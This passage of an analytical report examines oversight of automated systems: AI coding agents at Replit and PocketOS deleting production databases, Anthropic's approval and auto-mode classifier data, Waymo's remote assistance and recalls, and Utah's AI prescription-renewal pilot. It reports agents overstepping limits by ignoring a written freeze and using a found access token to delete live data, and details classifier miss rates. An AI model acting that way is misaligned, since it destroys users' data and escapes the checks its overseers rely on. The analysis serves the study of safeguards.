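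Much of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts. He did not publish his exact prompts, and The Stack considers "production" too grand a term for a quickly built test project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a 20 July post, reproduced by NDTV, that the agent had deleted production data. He wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised Lemkin a refund.

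### What Replit changed

Masad's team began separating development databases from production databases that weekend. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that month that the separation was in beta testing. Replit also added a planning mode that lets users discuss the app with the agent without changing its code.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read live data only through a read-only copy. Because of this separation, if the agent ran the same commands today, it would destroy test data but leave customers' records intact.

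Publishing a new version of an app can still delete production data, because Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to the production database, including deleted tables and columns. Replit flags changes that could lose data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. Renaming a column is especially risky, because Replit drops the old column's data unless the user confirms that it is a rename. The decision now falls to the user, who may have chosen Replit because they don't know how databases work.

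The documentation also notes that some apps use another company's database instead of the one Replit manages. Replit's statement about what the agent cannot modify covers only Replit's own production databases.

### Rules in words and limits in the system

A written rule is part of the model's input, along with the code, error messages and everything else it has read, and it makes some actions less likely. If an agent follows an instruction 9,999 times out of 10,000, it has about a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 10,000 opportunities. Repeating the rule eleven times helps less than one might expect, because the same model reads every copy and may disregard them all for the same reason.

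A limit built into the system works no matter how the model behaves. If the agent's credentials don't permit deletion, the database rejects the request, whether it came from a misread instruction, a bad guess or an attacker's text on a web page. But such a limit doesn't block any routes that its designers left open.

The loss at PocketOS in April 2026 shows the damage an agent can do through a route left open to it. PocketOS, by its founder's description, makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database while working on an unrelated problem. According to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent Railway's API a request to delete a storage volume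 (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used deleted them at once. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but this token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that the setup process didn't make clear which kind to choose. The deletion also made the backups appear to be gone, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model.

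Railway later recovered the data, and it now holds every deletion for 48 hours, including those made through the API, so people have time to reverse the mistake if an agent deletes the wrong volume. Railway also recommends its newer MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

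Agents can also cause damage by following suggestions from other software. When older versions of Prisma, a database tool, could not handle a database's current state, they suggested a command that wipes the whole database.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Requiring a person to approve each action is a common safeguard that falls between a written rule and a hard limit. Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on how this works in Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files.

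The widely repeated figure that users approve 93% of these requests comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The newer figure, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is 97%.

Neither number proves that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more suggestive, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, rather than because it is dangerous.

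Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace the requests with its own product. Even so, the true rate would have to be several times higher than the measured one for the approval step to be a dependable check.

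Experienced users rely on it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one user message and the agent's next stop.)

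Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder gave less weight to the rise in interruptions, concluding that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which need more correction. Watching works when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot, which left little time to notice and stop it.

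Users also loosen the controls. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A firm that relies on human approval as a safeguard may find that its employees have turned it off.

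### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on people who supervise automated equipment such as industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not automate. Operators have to watch a machine that is nearly always right and take over when something unusual happens.

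People are bad at this kind of monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators who no longer do the work also lose the skill and knowledge they need in an emergency. And if the machine decides faster and from more information than a person can handle, the person can't check its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

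The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the argument about vigilance, although Bainbridge's operators had too little to respond to, while the testers had so many requests that clicking "approve" could become a habit. Remote staff who respond to queries from robotaxis and doctors who review automated prescription renewals also supervise systems that are usually right.

Skill is a problem in the Replit case too. Lemkin was testing whether somebody could build a commercial app without a developer. Even if the agent had asked for approval before the deletion, he would have had to judge a database command that he had hoped not to need to understand.

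### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, then asked who would notice if the alarm failed. Anthropic's auto mode takes the first step by automating the monitoring. It became the default for new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026.

Auto mode lets Claude Code read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A separate model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system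 goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic has published several error rates for it:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded what the user had asked for | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands from the tester experiment | 11% |
| Attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

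The 17% figure is the most relevant to cases like Lemkin's because it comes from agents that overstepped in real work. It is also the least precise, because with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

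Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much harsher outside test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because the classifier does not check edits inside the project.

The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. Only one block in six would be justified, which would mean too many false alarms if each block interrupted a person. The false alarms do little harm when the agent is sent to find another route instead.

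Anthropic compared real-world sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between users or their projects.

In the tester experiment, human approval would have added almost nothing to the classifier's protection. The classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring both to approve every action would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, and human review takes far more time than the classifier.

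A classifier is still a statistical check, not a hard limit. Anthropic has added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, but this protection works only if the classifier recognises the action. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

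### How the workload changes the result

In the checkpoint formula at the start of the report, the share of errors that a reviewer catches is fixed. Suppose instead that it falls as the workload grows, from 90% at ten reviews a day to 50% at 200. Suppose also that one piece of work in 20 contains an error.

At ten reviews a day, the reviewer encounters an average of one error every two working days and misses about one every 20. At 200 reviews a day, the reviewer encounters ten errors a day and misses five. The workload is 20 times as large, and 100 times as many errors get through.

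Twenty reviewers checking ten pieces of work each would together miss one error a day, but employing them may cost more than the agent saves. For one reviewer to check all 200 and miss only one error every 20 days, the agent would have to make 100 times fewer errors.

The 90% and 50% figures are invented. Anthropic's testers did much worse, and a reviewer who caught 13.6% of errors would miss more than eight of the ten each day.

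### Reviewing only what cannot be undone

A common reply is that people should review only the few actions they can't reverse. In its February study, Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, a reviewer who can carefully check ten actions a day could cover agents that take 1,250 actions a day. Anthropic also argues against requiring people to approve every action, because such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

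Suppose that ten of the 200 daily actions in the example are irreversible, that they are as likely as the others to contain an error, and that an error in one of them does 100 times as much damage.

| Policy | Errors that get through per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 200 actions at 50% | 5.0 | 29.8 |
| Review only the ten irreversible actions at 90% | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| The same, but sorting overlooks two of the ten | 9.6 | 23.5 |
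| The same, but sorting overlooks four of the ten | 9.7 | 32.5 |

Reviewing only the irreversible actions lets through nearly twice as many errors but halves the cost. This advantage disappears if the sorting misses about a third of the irreversible actions.

It is hard to tell whether an action is reversible. Deleting a volume on Railway was reversible from the dashboard but irreversible through the API, and a rule based on the action's name would have treated both the same way. Lemkin, by contrast, believed for a time that a reversible loss was permanent. Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions comes from a model that classified each action in isolation, which can miss a sequence such as deleting an old backup and, some steps later, the data it protected.

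The reviewer also needs to know what the action will affect. The request that deleted the PocketOS database identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a reviewer would have had to look up the string to learn that it referred to live customer data. If the check had covered only Railway's dashboard, a reviewer would not have seen the request. The check has to be in the system that carries out the action, so that an agent cannot bypass it with a different tool or token.

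Reviewers can also become less vigilant when they have only a few reviews to do. If the agent improves to the point where one irreversible action in 1,000 is wrong, a person who reviews ten a day will see an error about once every 100 working days. After months without seeing an error, a reviewer may approve the next request without reading it. A firm could test for this by occasionally planting a harmless fake error, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many its reviewers catch.

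Making more actions reversible reduces the number that need review. Railway's 48-hour delay makes deletions reversible if someone notices the loss in that time. A delay like this cannot undo the disclosure when an agent has already sent a customer list to the wrong person.

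## Waymo's robotaxis and the restricted operating domain

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, restricts where and when its cars drive, and the cars can request advice from a remote employee when their software has low confidence. Waymo cannot rely on a grace period like Railway's 48 hours for reversing a deletion, because a collision cannot be reversed. A driverless car also makes far too many decisions for a person to approve each one in time. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so it has a longer record than any of the agents in the earlier cases.

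### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a company has designed an automated driving system to work. It can specify streets, speeds, weather, times of day, and whether the company has mapped the area. A company might let its cars use mapped city streets at up to 45 mph but keep them off freeways and out of snow. The domain is an envelope in Floridi's sense, except that the company picks a suitable part of the existing road network instead of building a suitable environment.

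In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves Waymo's operating domain, and the Public Utilities Commission oversees its passenger service. On 21 November 2025, the DMV expanded the domain in the north from the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose to the whole Bay Area and Sacramento, and in the south from little more than the city of Los Angeles to nearly everything down to the Mexican border (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025)). The Commission approved the matching passenger safety plan nine months later in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

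Waymo sets narrower limits than its permit requires and can change them within a day. When its cars began using Los Angeles freeways, only some customers could book freeway trips, and one early passenger noted that his car never exceeded 65 mph, the posted limit (FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*).

The domain also determines how much a car must do without help. SAE J3016, the industry's standard classification, puts a system at level 4 if it can handle everything inside its domain by itself, and at level 3 if a person must be ready to take over. When a level 4 car cannot continue, it has to reach a "minimal risk condition", which often means stopping. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He argues that level 3 may better describe a car that pauses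 in a moving lane to wait for advice where a human driver would not.

### How a car asks for help

When a Waymo car reaches an intersection where the traffic lights have failed, its software treats the intersection as a four-way stop. In some cases it also sends a request to a human remote assistance agent to check that it is safe to proceed. The car waits for the reply, which usually comes quickly, and then crosses.

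Waymo's remote agents give advice but do not drive the cars. Waymo (2026) reported having about 70 on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The car itself triggers this checkpoint, so it catches only errors in situations that the software registers as uncertain. If the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, it sends no request. Advice can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven operators of automated vehicles, and all of them claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's staff doubt this because of a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car.

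### Scale and safety record

Waymo's fleet grew from just over 2,500 vehicles at the end of 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026. Over the same period, its ride service expanded from five cities to 15 metropolitan areas. By the spring of 2026, it was providing more than half a million trips a week.

The best-known safety figures come from Waymo, which currently claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also claims to be 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians, based on 170 million miles (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*). These comparisons depend on an estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same trips, and Waymo has an interest in the result.

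The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. This independent analysis supports Waymo's claim to be improving, but it does not test the 95% figure because it compares Waymo's cars with their own past record rather than with human drivers.

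Crash rates also leave out much of what has gone wrong, such as cars blocking a fire engine or driving at speed past road workers without hitting anyone. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also disrupt emergency services and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

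### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo reported in a filing to the Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But so many requested confirmation at about the same time that the agents fell behind, and cars stood in the road waiting. Waymo suspended service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service a day later.

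*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco Chronicle later wrote of 1,600 stalled vehicles, as quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), but the figure almost certainly refers to stoppages, because it is nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area. At a March hearing, the city's supervisors showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind robotaxis.

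CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* attributes the stoppages to the loss of the mobile network, which cut the cars off from Waymo's staff. Waymo blames the backlog of requests. Smith, writing within days of the event, considered both explanations and a third, that the cars rejected the advice they received. Waymo's explanation is probably at least partly true, since the company could have blamed a network failure on somebody else. Both causes could also have contributed.

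CBS News counted 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. The city's emergency managers could not reach Waymo that night until the mayor called the company himself. Waymo later apologised for this.

### Why ten agents can be plenty and then far too few

Waymo wrote its confirmation rule early in its deployment, when it had few cars on the road. An example with invented numbers shows why such a rule can work for years and then fail in an afternoon.

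Suppose a company has 300 cars and ten remote agents, and an agent needs one minute on average to answer a request. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour at a random time. The agents receive five requests a minute and could answer ten. By the standard formula for a queue of this kind, about 4% of requests have to wait, and those wait an average of 12 seconds.

Then the power fails in a district where 100 of the cars are driving. Each car needs an agent's answer at every dark signal and then drives for two minutes to the next one. If no car had to wait, each would send a request every three minutes, and the 100 cars would send about 33 a minute. The agents can answer only ten a minute, even if they ignore the other 200 cars. Each car in the district therefore gets through one signal every ten minutes. It drives for two of those minutes, spends one with an agent and waits for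 the other seven, so about 80 of the 100 cars are standing still at any moment.

| Situation | Requests per minute if no car waits | Requests the agents can answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5 | 10 | 4% of requests wait, for about 12 seconds |
| Power cut, request at every dark signal | 33 from the affected cars alone | 10 | 80 of 100 affected cars stand still |
| Power cut, request at one dark signal in ten | 8 from the whole fleet | 10 | Requests wait about 15 seconds on average |

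Ten agents are enough for 300 cars only if the cars' problems are unrelated, because then few cars usually need help at the same time. A power cut gives many cars the same problem at once. This is a correlated failure, as when several copies of a model misread the same request, but it also overwhelms the people who are supposed to catch the errors. Cars from other districts also have to wait if they share the same agents.

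The company in the example could prevent the jam by hiring more agents, but it would need at least 34, and most of them would be idle on an ordinary day. Waymo chose instead to reduce the requests. It began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively", as in the last row of the table.

That fix could let more errors through if the confirmations were preventing some. Waymo's post gives no figure for how often an agent told a car not to go. If agents never did, the confirmations only wasted time, but if they prevented a bad crossing once in every 1,000 crossings, about seven of that day's crossings would have gone wrong without them.

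Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)). Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University described an "operational management failure" in handling many cars that needed help at once (Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). Smith suspects that companies are bad at deciding which request to answer first. Photographs from that day show some robotaxis blocking others, so agents would have had to free certain cars before the rest could move, which a first-come, first-served queue would not do.

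Recovery crews, like remote agents, are easily overwhelmed when many cars need them at once. During the 4 July celebrations in 2026, Waymo cars that had been idling in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Remote advice cannot move a car with an empty battery, so someone has to fetch it.

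### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove into it.

Waymo reported this as a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it could not cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them and changes their software and instructions remotely, so they did not have to go back to a garage.

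The interim remedy narrowed what Waymo calls the "approved scope of operation". Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this on the day of the incident, four days before its safety board decided on a recall. The software that had driven into the water did not change while engineers worked on a permanent fix. In its May acknowledgement letter, NHTSA (2026) marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report.

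Whether such a limit works depends on how well Waymo can predict where water will collect. In early May, a Waymo car stalled on a wet street in Austin while, according to witnesses, human drivers in the next lane passed without difficulty (Traffic Technology Today). The same month, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), even though every car had already received the interim remedy.

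In San Francisco, the cars later made the opposite mistake. On 18 November heavy rain flooded several streets, and a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole, blocking one of the few passable lanes. Other drivers steered into deeper water to get round it. One passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times. Another was stuck for half an hour while three specialists tried to move her car remotely. Waymo suspended the service for the day only after its cars had obstructed traffic.

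Stopping protected the passengers from the water better than driving on would have, but it moved part of the risk to the drivers behind. The right choice depends on how deep the water is, how fast traffic is moving and whether there is room to pull over. Rules based on forecasts cannot determine the right choice for a car already on the road.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said at the time that freeway driving was "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director at Waymo, added that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Within a year, Waymo had taken its cars off freeways altogether because of construction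 and police activity.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
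| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bans driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |

The June filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes it steered between the cones because it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs, lights and police ahead.

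Twelve of the 13 incursions in the spring happened on two days. If the cars had been making unrelated mistakes, the incidents would probably have been spread more evenly. All the cars run the same software, so cones that mislead one are likely to mislead the next. Thirteen human drivers would not all misread a closure the same way, although some might follow the car in front.

This uniformity also has an advantage, since Waymo could change the rules for its whole fleet the day after each of the two clusters, which no authority could do with human drivers. But a change made the next day was too late to keep the second car, or the seventh, out of the closure. Smith's complaint that operators treat each car as independent seems to apply here too, since a fleet that shared warnings within minutes could have kept the later cars out.

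Besides narrowing the domain, the June remedy included new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and arranged for more remote assistance inside construction zones. Every driverless car had the software by 29 June, and public freeway rides returned in July, starting in Phoenix.

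On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. Waymo says that its encounters with construction zones on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV nevertheless found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were in the closures, and noted that the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrections. It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

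Waymo then stopped its freeway service in every state and, on 19 November, filed two more recalls, each covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo has no permanent fix yet for the first, which concerns closed freeway lanes, so its cars are staying off freeways for now. The second concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo had already finished updating the software for this on 6 November.

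### Narrowing the domain as a repair

Waymo narrowed the operating domain after the flood in April, after both clusters of construction incidents in the spring, and again in November. This repair takes hours instead of weeks and works before anyone understands the cause. It is also a hard limit, unlike the written freeze that Replit's agent ignored, because Waymo controls the routes and a car kept off freeways cannot drive into a closed freeway lane.

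Software repairs have a worse record here. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the new software worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations it is examining happened after the date Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Waymo can't exclude school buses from its domain without giving up city streets, at least at the start and end of the school day.

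Customers bear most of the burden of a narrower operating domain. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing freeway access could make trips longer and more expensive in a state like California. Some customers will presumably drive themselves instead. If Waymo's safety figures are even roughly right, that adds some risk, though nobody has measured how much.

Restricting the domain also works better for some hazards than for others. Freeway ramps and city boundaries stay in one place, so Waymo can map them and keep its cars from crossing them. Weather and roadworks can put a street outside the domain while a car is driving on it, and the car then has to detect the change and respond safely.

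Waymo's incidents show failures at each stage of this process. The Phoenix closures were planned before the cars set out, but the cars either did not receive the information or did not use it. In the Bay Area in May, some cars failed to recognise a closure from the cones alone. In San Antonio, the software detected the water but continued driving. In San Francisco in December, the cars detected the dark signals but responded so cautiously that they blocked the streets.

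Robbins wants companies to know the boundaries of a machine's envelope before they deploy it, but Waymo has learned some of its boundaries from incidents. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands to 15 cities, its cars keep meeting situations they have no set response for. Restricting the streets, speeds and weather in which the cars operate does not exclude most of the surprises that can happen on streets.

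### Does restriction pay for its own removal?

Waymo tells its critics that restrictions and recalls are part of how it learns. Its spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as the company moves into more complex driving environments (Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). On this view, Waymo gains experience at low risk in a narrow domain, uses it to improve the cars, and then widens the domain. If that is right, Waymo should lift restrictions over time and rarely reimpose them.

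| Limit | When it was loosened | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted area in California | November 2025, with wider service from August 2026 | Still in force on surface streets |
| Number of cities | From five to 15 in a year | Pauses in some cities during floods |
| Freeways | November 2025 | Restrictions in April and May 2026, return in the summer, ban and nationwide withdrawal in November |
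| Rain and flood-prone roads | No permanent loosening reported | Tighter limits from April 2026, service suspended in San Francisco on 18 November |
| Human confirmation at dark signals | After the power cut in December 2025 | No reported return |

The limits on geography mostly stayed lifted. That supports Waymo's argument, because driving on ordinary streets in one city seems to be good preparation for ordinary streets in another. The limits on conditions came back, and the freeway limit returned even after a fix for the problem that had caused it. Experience seems to help less with closures, floods and police operations, which are rare, vary from case to case and do not appear on the map.

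Waymo's defenders could argue that a year is short, and that pausing, correcting and returning is a careful way to learn. Its conduct in the spring fits that description well, since it restricted freeway driving within a day of each cluster. The argument is weaker for the autumn, when the nationwide withdrawal came only after the state's order, by which time 11 incidents had accumulated in about six weeks.

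The June software might also have reduced the rate of incursions without preventing them all. There were 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but the rate could have fallen substantially if Waymo's cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn. The recall reports give the number of incidents and vehicles, but not the freeway miles driven or the number of closures that cars passed correctly. With those two figures, the DMV could tell whether the cars had become safer or had simply encountered fewer closures.

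## Prescription renewals in Utah, with a short drug list and staged doctor review

Waymo and its regulators loosened and tightened the limits on its cars in response to events. When Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, the parties planned in advance how to loosen the limits on it. At first, doctors check every decision before the prescription goes out. Later they check only after it has gone out, and finally they check only a sample.

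The system belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company whose patients describe their symptoms to an AI system and can pay for a video visit with a doctor. Utah announced the pilot in January 2026. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend rules for companies that want to test AI products. For this pilot, it made exceptions to laws including those on professional licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

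### Why renewals, and which drugs

A refill is another supply under a prescription that is still valid, while a renewal authorises more once the refills have run out. Usually only a licensed prescriber can renew a prescription. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, writes that patients' emailed requests add unpaid work to prescribers' heavy administrative load, and that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time.

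A renewal is also a smaller decision than a new prescription because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug and dose. The system only has to decide whether something has changed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, allows Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but not to start a drug or change a treatment plan. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

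The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memo cites a kidney test as relevant.

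### From request to pharmacy

Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a network with records of filled prescriptions. If the records include a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI system asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor.

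The system must refer cases that are complex, raise safety concerns or contain conflicting information. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
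| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In the third stage, doctors also analyse the escalated cases every quarter. The agreement names measures for moving between stages, such as how often doctors agree with the AI system, but sets no minimum result for any of them. Under the reliability profiles for finance, testers are meant to set such minimums before the runs start. Without minimums in the agreement, the office has to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

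Press accounts describe the stages differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. With nine classes on the list, that would mean 2,250 reviews instead of reviews for 250 patients. The agreement requires doctors to check every case in the second stage, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10%.

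### Agreement with doctors

Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits to support its application. The AI system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Utah officials said the comparison helped them decide to proceed, according to Medical Economics (2026). Company scientists wrote the paper, and nobody had reviewed it independently when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on it in July.

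A match rate of 99.2% means four mismatches in 500, and with a sample that small, the true mismatch rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. The larger problem is that the study tested a different task, urgent care, where patients arrive with a new complaint. Renewal patients usually feel fine, and the system has to notice the few for whom the drug has become dangerous.

High agreement with doctors is easy to reach when unsafe requests are rare. If five of 500 renewal requests should be refused, a program that approved everything would agree with a perfect doctor 99% of the time and miss all five.

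In May, the state published results from the first five months of the pilot itself.

| Doctronic's decision | Share of cases | What the reviewing doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 72% | 91% appropriate, 9% needed more information |
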